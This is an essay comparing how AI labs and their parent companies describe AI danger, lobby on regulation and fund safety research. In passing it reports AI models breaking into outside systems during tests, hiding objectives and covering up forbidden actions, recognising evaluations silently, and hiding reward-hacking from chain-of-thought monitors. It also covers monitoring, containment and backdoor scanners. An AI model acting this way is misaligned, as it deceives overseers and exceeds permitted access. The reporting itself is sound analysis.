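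OpenAI gives the same reason for building AI and for limiting it. In its statement *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that AI should give people more power, so there should be limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They want these limits to evolve, and they want labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the statement also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for the evolving limits, since they can always rise. The thresholds could constrain OpenAI, but only if someone outside the company decides which safeguards are sufficient.

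OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license powerful models, but in 2025 he told it that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

In a 145-page paper published in April 2025, Google DeepMind's safety researchers named the permanent destruction of humanity as an example of the severe harm they wanted to prevent. They concentrated on people misusing AI and on AI pursuing aims its developers never intended, and they thought very capable AI might arrive by 2030. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Demis Hassabis, who wants an industry body to oversee the labs, has also backed calls for greater caution about AI that improves itself.

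In November 2025, Suleyman described Microsoft's aim as "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that always serves people, works mostly on particular problems such as medical diagnosis, and has limited freedom to act on its own. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring explanation of how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. Unlike Amodei, who wants to limit how fast labs advance, Suleyman wants to restrict the kind of system they build. He hasn't said which of Microsoft's planned frontier models this would rule out.

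In July 2025, Zuckerberg described "personal superintelligence" as an assistant that helps each user reach their own goals. The main danger he described was that a few companies would use AI to automate everyone's work, and his remedy was to give more people more AI. He mentioned safety briefly, promising that Meta would be rigorous about reducing risks and careful about which models it released for anyone to download. But a personal assistant would also help a user who wants to make a weapon, and he did not explain how Meta would handle that conflict.

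Ownership explains little of the difference in how the labs describe danger. Google and Meta are both advertising companies, but Google DeepMind's researchers write about extinction as bluntly as Anthropic's chief executive does, while Meta says the least about danger. The founders' histories explain more. Hassabis and Amodei both worried about dangerous AI before they ran large companies, whereas Zuckerberg came to the subject from social networks.

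### What Anthropic tells investors

The risk section of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that it takes up 93 of 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

The length is weak evidence of candour, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The wording is more revealing, especially beside what Anthropic's people say elsewhere:

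| | To the public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance | "Concerns have been raised" that advanced AI could pose existential risks |
| Controlling AI | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, says there is no plan yet for superintelligence | Safeguards are "incomplete", and measuring how well models follow human intentions may get harder |
| AI that improves itself | Labs must pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it |
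| Slowing down | "We must slow the pace" | Only if the whole industry does, again in Mowshowitz's reading |

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's SEC filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), mostly supports him. Anthropic attributes the concerns to people "within our organization" as well as to outside researchers and regulators, but never says that the company shares them. A reader wouldn't guess from this that its chief executive puts the risk at 10% or more.

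The prospectus describes smaller dangers much more openly. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal beyond completing their tasks. It also warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. These admissions give plaintiffs and regulators something specific to use, so they create more legal and regulatory risk for Anthropic than a general warning would.

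State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) predicted in September that Anthropic's lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, liability and reputation. The prediction was largely right. For instance, after describing how AI might advance faster than the company can make it safe, Anthropic adds that this could adversely affect its business. But the law requires companies to disclose what could cost shareholders money, and human extinction doesn't fit easily into that category.

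The difference over self-improvement is harder to explain as legal style. Readers of the essays could easily conclude that Anthropic might forgo self-improving AI, while investors learn that its business depends on it. The two positions can be consistent, since a company can want limits on how fast every lab moves while refusing to slow down alone. Anthropic also told investors in a September draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). If that spending doesn't bring returns, rivals have less reason to copy it, which weakens the Race to the Top.

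### What the parent companies tell theirs

Alphabet tells its investors much less about the dangers that concern Google DeepMind. In its annual report for 2024, Alphabet warned that AI could raise ethical, legal and technical problems that might damage its brands and reduce demand for its products. It did not discuss extinction or losing control of AI, although Google DeepMind's researchers published their paper on both two months later.

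The two documents are compatible. Alphabet sells advertising, cloud computing and much else, and its lawyers have to list AI among the risks to all of these businesses. The researchers were writing for other researchers, and their paper doesn't oblige Alphabet to act. But a parent company can benefit from its lab's reputation for seriousness without adopting the lab's views. Microsoft is in the same position. Suleyman warns about systems nobody can contain, while Microsoft tells shareholders that problems with AI could harm its reputation.

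An independent lab issues warnings and sells shares as the same company, so it can't split those messages between a lab and a parent company. This makes Anthropic's inconsistencies easier to find, but they don't show that Anthropic is less honest than Alphabet.

OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare, but it published two different messages on one day in September 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The company also announced that its AI agents now did 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) treats the second post as a boast that undercuts the first. Both posts could be true, and the second supports Pachocki's point, since people can't closely check agents that do three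 times as much work as they do. But OpenAI was also advertising the kind of system that he said it couldn't fully monitor.

### Which laws do they support?

In 2024, a California bill called SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's proposed power to penalise careless practices before any harm occurred. After the bill's author made some of these changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than a hundred current and former employees of frontier labs, including Google DeepMind, urged Newsom to sign it, which shows that some of a lab's staff can disagree with its parent company's lobbying. Newsom vetoed the bill.

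California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, mostly requires openness. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar federal or European commitments, and trade groups that Google helps to fund lobbied against it. Supporting SB 53 was easy for Anthropic, since it already published a framework. Its stance on SB 1047 is better evidence of its willingness to accept regulation, because that bill could have hurt it. Anthropic was more open to SB 1047 than the other labs were, but it still worked to weaken the enforcement.

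The companies also disagreed over a federal proposal in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for it. Amodei argued against it in public, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

By late 2026 the federal debate had turned to limits on the labs. Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside each lab, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a controlled pace for frontier development as a whole. He notes that a White House accord on superintelligence already recommends steps such as placing evaluators inside labs. OpenAI's thresholds could fit into such a law, but OpenAI presents them as a starting point for shared standards, which labs would be free to abandon unless the law required them.

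Labs and their leaders also show their priorities through political donations. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state regulation of AI. OpenAI describes the gift as personal, but he is the company's president and co-wrote its statement on keeping people in control. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees to elect state politicians friendly to the industry.

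Parent companies' ordinary lobbying is weaker evidence of their labs' views. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with roughly $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic, but much of Meta's spending concerned child safety, competition and privacy. Outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's lobbying reflected the views of its AI researchers, or whether the company consulted them.

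### The dispute of November 2026

On November 25, six days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside the company. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said some employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once that is safe. The argument is that people should let self-driving cars drive if they crash less often than human drivers, and that if AI also becomes better than people at preventing disasters, refusing its decisions would lead to avoidable deaths.

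Mills also collected similar remarks by Amodei. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

The companies responded in different ways:

- **Anthropic:** A spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei then called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will.
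- **OpenAI:** Altman had already called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".
- **Meta:** Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".
- **Microsoft AI:** Suleyman sided with Amodei against rivals' slogans, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.
- **Google DeepMind:** Neither Mills nor Castro reports any reply from the lab.

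Amodei rejects letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

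Amodei's distinction is sensible, but giving AI many small tasks can add up to letting it govern. Suppose a health service lets AI choose drug doses, then decide who gets a scarce organ, then divide the budget among hospitals. Each step might save lives, but by the last one AI is allocating public money, and nobody voted for that. The rivals who condemn a handover haven't said where they would stop either, and their companies sell agents that take on more tasks every year.

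The argument also confuses what people expect with what they want. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who said the industry shares the intuition that AI rule "is inevitable", not that it is good. OpenAI published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. Two weeks before the Axios report, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described the same resignation in an employee of a large lab, who called rule by AI "not my preferred outcome" but saw no alternative. So the attitude probably exists well beyond Anthropic, and the evidence that Anthropic's staff welcome AI rule comes from people Mills doesn't name.

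Rivals also had commercial reasons to condemn such talk. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately feared it would feed a public backlash against the whole industry. They lose nothing by condemning it, and doing so makes the leading lab look strange.

### Sincere warning, or marketing?

Critics give several reasons for seeing safety warnings as a business tactic. One is that warning that AI could kill everyone makes it sound capable enough to run a company's accounts. Another is that talk of extinction may distract from present harms such as plagiarism. A third is that if lawmakers let only a few trusted companies handle such a dangerous product, those companies gain protection from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture.

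Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and others gave up valuable shares when they quit their labs. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before he worked in the industry.

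This is convincing evidence that Amodei believes what he says. It doesn't show that his proposals are good for anyone but Anthropic, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, attacks them on this point. Karpf accepts that the concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. Embedded evaluators might hope for much better-paid jobs at the lab they were judging. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, and says that supervisors inside banks work only because the government requires them. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab, so Karpf's objection applies mainly to the voluntary version Anthropic has started.

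The warnings help Anthropic commercially. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out that investors bought the company's shares despite the warning. They might have bought as many without it, but a warning that does so little commercial harm can't prove much about the company's motives.

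A lab would give better evidence of its sincerity by proposing rules that hurt it. If Anthropic were six months ahead and the law made every lab wait three months before each new model, all of them would lose sales, but Anthropic would keep its lead. If the law instead held back only the most capable model until outsiders had approved its safeguards, rivals could catch up in the meantime. A leading lab that campaigned for the second law, and kept campaigning while it was ahead, would be hard to accuse of seeking an advantage. If a lab stopped talking about extinction once it had the law it wanted, its warnings would look much more like marketing.

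Losses that a lab accepts alone are also evidence that it means what it says. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but that is the company's own account. Anthropic also refused to drop certain limits on military use, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its models. This is stronger evidence because the penalty was public and imposed by others.

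The same tests apply to reassuring messages. Meta's "personal superintelligence" suits a company that wants everyone to carry its assistant, and Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" suits one that sells software to cautious businesses. Neither company has yet pointed to a product it gave up for the sake of its message.

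## Do independent and embedded labs do different safety research?

A lab's research is better evidence of which dangers it takes seriously than its warnings are, because research uses scarce staff and chips. If ownership shaped that research, embedded labs would presumably favour problems in their parent company's products, such as a chatbot that insults customers, and independent labs would favour dangers from future AI. Microsoft and Meta fit this pattern fairly well, but Google DeepMind doesn't, since its researchers work on much the same problems as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

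### What the safety teams work on

Much of this research is on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). The labs also test models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards against misuse.

| | Main lines of safety research | A result from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's character, tests of honesty, interpretability, cyberattacks | A tool that puts a model's internal activity into words |
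| OpenAI | Monitoring models' written reasoning, containing agents, testing for dangerous abilities | Penalising a model for writing about cheating taught it to hide the cheating |
| Google DeepMind | Supervising models that outperform people, monitoring, interpretability | A popular interpretability tool did worse than a simple one |
| Microsoft | Attacking its own products, finding tampered models | A scanner for hidden triggers in downloaded models |
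| Meta | Safeguards that developers can add to their own products | Free software that checks whether an agent is still doing what its user asked |

Anthropic's alignment team tests whether Claude stays honest and harmless, and it also develops data and methods for training Claude, according to Anthropic's *Alignment*. The company's *Frontier Red Team* describes a group that stress-tests models to find out what they can do, mostly in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. That group also offers to look for security flaws in open-source software.

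Anthropic's interpretability researchers study activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes before it writes each word. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe these numbers in English and another copy to rebuild them from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must carry much of the same information. The training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a description could still mislead a human reader, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods. When they used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than in ordinary use,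 so its good score is weaker evidence of how it normally behaves.

OpenAI has done influential work on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. In March 2025, its researchers used one model to monitor another's reasoning during coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of attempts to cheat, compared with 60% when it could see only the coding model's actions. The researchers then penalised the coding model for writing about cheating. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the penalty mainly hid the cheating. Containment has become more prominent in OpenAI's work since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes sealed environments for models in research, close monitoring when staff use them, and further protections for the public.

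Google DeepMind set out its safety research programme in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 paper on severe harm from AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental tasks as well as skilled people. The paper focuses on misuse and misalignment, but it also identifies honest mistakes and harms that arise when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault.

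To prevent misuse, the lab would test models for dangerous abilities, restrict who can use those abilities, watch for abuse and protect the models from theft. It proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train models to have the right aims, with AI helping people to judge work they couldn't judge alone. For example, one copy of a model might point out errors in another's long proof. The second, in case this training fails, is to monitor the model and limit its access to important systems, as the lab would with an employee it doesn't trust.

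The DeepMind researchers compared their plan with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. They thought Anthropic put less weight on robust training, monitoring and security, and that OpenAI expected too much from having AI do alignment research. These are differences of emphasis, and Anthropic has since moved closer to DeepMind on monitoring.

### Two interpretability teams change course

For several years the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared the ambitious goal of explaining everything a neural network does by breaking it into understandable parts. They often used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into thousands of simpler components. Ideally each component has one meaning, such as "this user wants to cause harm".

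DeepMind's team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, and published the disappointing results in March 2025. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations did better, especially on kinds of requests that weren't in its training data. That December, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring its progress.

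Anthropic made a similar announcement a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now favours work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may soon catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to investigate why its models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Its tools for translating activations into text now support monitors on live traffic, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

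An embedded lab announced this change before an independent one did, but ideas moved in both directions. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced the DeepMind team's decision. That model often detected when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals for this, the model misbehaved somewhat more.

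Commercial pressure may partly explain both changes, since a monitor that catches a misbehaving agent is also useful to paying customers. But the old approach had also disappointed the people who knew it best. Ownership doesn't explain the shift, because an independent lab and an embedded one both made it.

Researchers at the three labs also agree that AI's reasoning should stay readable. In July 2025, some from each lab signed a joint paper asking developers to keep it that way. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, made the same case in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, which Google launched in September 2026 as a forum for its own and outside researchers (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). But GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor even after OpenAI's own researchers had explained why that would be dangerous. A safety team can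 identify a problem and still lack the influence, or a good enough method, to prevent it in the next model.

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's AI red team attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, and in January 2025 it published lessons from testing more than 100 of them. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner for models that an attacker has trained to behave normally until the input contains a particular phrase. A company that downloads such a model would have no reason to suspect it.

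Meta's research has produced many safeguards for other developers. In April 2025, Meta released LlamaFirewall, free software for protecting AI agents. One part monitors an agent's reasoning for signs that instructions hidden in a web page have diverted it from the user's request.

These choices suit each company's business. Microsoft sells other labs' models as well as its own, so it needs ways to check models it didn't train. Meta gave its Llama models away and couldn't watch how people used them, so it needed safeguards that developers could run themselves. Both companies say they want to build AI smarter than people, but neither has published a plan for controlling it that is as detailed as Google DeepMind's. Google also sells software and advertising, so having a parent company can't fully explain the difference. DeepMind's founders hired people to work on long-term safety before most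 of the industry took the subject seriously, and that probably matters more.

### Whom the safety teams answer to

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, while Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

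The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also closed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Both accounts describe separate leaders for areas such as cybersecurity and biology, so they differ less than they seem to. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, worries that no single team now assesses all the risks together. For instance, a model might pass each specialist's test but still be dangerous because it can both break into a laboratory's computers and design a pathogen. Jain could catch this, but only if someone is responsible for testing such combinations.

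Google DeepMind's alignment and interpretability researchers work inside the lab, but Google has moved the people who test its models for weapons risks into its global affairs team. Anthropic's alignment researchers also work closely with the people who train Claude, and do some of the training themselves. At all three labs, many safety researchers depend on the goodwill of the people whose models they study.

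### Counting safety papers

Several people have tried to compare labs by counting their publications. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered which research the companies had commercial reasons to pursue. They expected companies to neglect three areas unless governments or charities paid for them: the safety of many AI systems interacting, designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately made misaligned for study. The prediction about model organisms was too pessimistic, as Anthropic has since published several such studies, including tests in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

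*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) used a wider definition and a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 (12.5%) dealt with safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They paid less attention to problems after release, such as biased decisions, persuasive chatbots and errors in medical use. Both independent and embedded labs show this gap, perhaps because research on harm from a product already on sale can embarrass the company selling it.

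Finke compared the labs' recent output more directly in *how much of ai labs research is safety*, using a language model to estimate from titles how likely each of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers was to be about safety. Up to 2025, safety's share of output had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. The margins of error overlapped or nearly did, so the ranking of the labs is much less certain than the fall at Anthropic.

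A newer count again used a language model to sort papers. It covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, of which about 2,300 were on AI safety. Google DeepMind researchers worked on at least 107 of these, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51.

### Why the counts mislead

The conference figures include twice as many safety papers from DeepMind, the embedded lab, as from Anthropic, but DeepMind is a much larger research organisation. If it had three times as many researchers as Anthropic, twice as many safety papers would mean a smaller share of its effort. Anthropic also publishes much of its work on its own websites, which a count of conference papers leaves out. A reader pointed out that Finke's count similarly missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog.

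Unpublished work causes a bigger distortion. Labs rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, but they gain goodwill by publishing safety research. If a lab with 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects publishes 50 of each, half its papers are about safety, although safety is only a tenth of its work. Google DeepMind's many papers on biology, weather and games have the opposite effect. They lower safety's share of its papers but don't show how it divides its effort on Gemini. One of Finke's readers was probably right to conclude that only private data could answer his question.

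People also disagree about what counts as safety. Anthropic's *Research* lists 232 posts by seven teams, assuming no post appears under two of them. The share that concerns safety depends on which teams we include:

| Teams included | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 85 | 37% |
| Those two and the Frontier Red Team | 124 | 53% |
| Those three and societal impacts | 154 | 66% |

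OpenAI's *Safety* page is just as mixed. Recent entries include a system for stopping runaway AI jobs and new protections for teenagers. Both are worthwhile, but they require different expertise, and a lab could do a lot of one while neglecting the other.

Reported totals can differ even for a single study. Stein-Perlman's *iaps mapping technical safety research at ai companies* reproduces a summary in which Delaney and colleagues included 80 papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a page by IAPS, the institute that published the study, gives 61 for the same labs and months. That difference could easily reverse a close ranking.

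### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing

Computing power would be a better measure than papers, because a lab can't use the same chip for two experiments at once. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out in that time how to control AI much smarter than people.

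The promise applied only to the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had secured 100,000 by then, the team's share would have been 20,000. If it had a million chips by 2027, those 20,000 would be 2% of the total, and OpenAI would still have kept the promise.

OpenAI apparently didn't keep even this narrower promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never got close to its share of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had struggled for computing power while safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic to do similar work.

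OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company throughout this period, but no public evidence shows that it tried to enforce the promise. An independent lab with a nonprofit meant to protect its mission broke the industry's clearest commitment of resources. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta never made a comparable promise, so we can't conclude that they would have treated a safety team better.

The labs don't publish current figures that would let outsiders compare the shares of staff or computing they devote to safety research. The available figures are old and cover different things. In August 2024, DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote that it had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% since. That same month, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term risks at OpenAI had left. A lab could show its priorities by publishing,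 each quarter, the share of its experimental computing that goes to safety, using a consistent definition.

### What researchers may publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers. The lab held generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. An employee said the lab had stopped one paper because it showed Gemini to be less capable or less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. The lab had reportedly also stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. Finke says safety researchers he knows at the lab find it harder to get resources or permission to publish, but this is second-hand.

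The review protects Google's products, but independent labs also have products to protect, so the parent company may not be to blame. OpenAI has revealed little about how it builds its leading models since GPT-4 in 2023. Until May 2024, it also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Wired reported in December 2025 that an economist had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy. Safe Superintelligence is the most secretive lab, although it has the fewest commercial pressures.

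Anthropic can also restrict what outsiders publish about it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers, who work for the independent evaluator METR, changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews. Even when unused, such a right may affect a review, because reviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften criticism before the company sees it.

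Both kinds of lab let researchers publish discouraging results about their field. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is Evan Hubinger's public adaptation of a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic. He thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. DeepMind published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, even though its team had invested heavily in them. Labs seem more nervous about papers that make a current product look worse than a rival's, though customers and regulators need those papers most.

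Some secrecy is good for safety. A paper that explains exactly how a lab detects people trying to build a weapon would help those people avoid detection. But outsiders can't tell whether a lab is withholding a paper for this reason or because it would embarrass the lab.

### Science, games and economics

The labs' research differs most clearly outside safety. Google DeepMind presents a very wide range of work on its website, including AlphaGo, which plays Go; Genie, which generates virtual worlds; and SIMA, an agent that learns inside them. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Google's funding made much of this work possible.

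The contrast is now weaker. Anthropic's science team has 20 posts on its research page, and its economics team has 28. It is unclear what will happen to DeepMind's non-Gemini researchers after the reorganisation of August 2026.

Some science projects also speed up AI, so doing them doesn't necessarily make a lab more cautious. In 2025 DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms. It found a faster way to multiply certain grids of numbers, a problem mathematicians had been stuck on for decades, and it also cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A lab could fairly describe the same project as basic science, product development or an early step towards AI that improves itself.

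### Where should a safety researcher work?

Many safety researchers would rather work at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind. *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, an online post from around the time of the dispute over SB 1047, argues that too many of them choose Anthropic. Google has many talented people and owns its computers, so it may well build the most capable models, which will need good safety researchers nearby. Anthropic rents its computing from companies that could decide to compete with it. Its stronger safety culture also makes it a pleasant place to work, so it may attract researchers who would add more elsewhere.

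Others replied that Anthropic's culture is a good reason to work there. They guessed that Anthropic gives each safety researcher more computing power, and they thought strong researchers do better work when they are together. One of them had spent many hours trying to influence both companies and considered DeepMind too large and bureaucratic to change. This person thought Anthropic's culture wasn't yet good enough either, but was close enough for extra people to make a difference. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate.

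Part of the disagreement is about how safety work fits together. If one failure anywhere can cause a disaster, a good researcher achieves little at a lab that is weak in other areas. If several safeguards back each other up, the same researcher helps most where the safeguards are weakest. Suppose safety at a lab depends on three tasks. A strong lab has a 90% chance of getting each one right, a weak lab has a 50% chance, and a new researcher raises the chance for one task by 10 percentage points:

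| | Strong lab's chance of avoiding disaster | Weak lab's chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks must succeed | Rises from 72.9% to 81% | Rises from 12.5% to 15% |
| One success is enough | Rises from 99.9% to 100% | Rises from 87.5% to 90% |

The researcher should join the strong lab if every task has to succeed, and the weak lab if one success is enough. Real labs fall between these two cases. Guarding a model against theft is closer to the first case, where any single failure means overall failure, while monitoring an agent can be closer to the second because it can involve several independent checks.

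How the researcher hopes to have an effect also matters. A published method can help every lab, whoever paid for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, and DeepMind's team learned from Anthropic's experiments. Someone who wants to do this kind of work should compare the computing power, colleagues and freedom to publish that each lab offers, since ownership is a poor guide to any of them.

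Ownership matters more to researchers who want to influence the company's decisions. At Google DeepMind, a researcher who persuades the head of the lab may still have to persuade Google, as Alex Turner found when he tried to change its policy on government contracts. Kanchwala reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that two of DeepMind's interpretability researchers, Engels and Bilal Chughtai, resigned in September 2026 with public warnings about the pace of AI. Both had helped write the team's new plan less than a year earlier. But Leike and Jacob Coxon also left independent labs in protest, so having no parent company doesn't guarantee that leaders will listen. Anthropic currently looks like the better choice for influence, mainly because more of its leaders already share the researchers' worries.

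Researchers can also work outside the labs. Chughtai now works for BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety, according to 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026). The post about Anthropic and DeepMind treats the choice between a lab and an outside organisation as more important than the choice of lab. It warns that the public might see anyone who worked at a lab as tainted, especially after an AI disaster. So far, working at a lab hasn't held people back. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to a nonprofit and then to the American government's AI safety institute, and Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR. Outsiders can criticise a lab without risking their jobs, but they often see much less of its work. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's risk report, they had only the company's internal version of the report to work from.

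## Do independent labs set and keep stricter safety rules?

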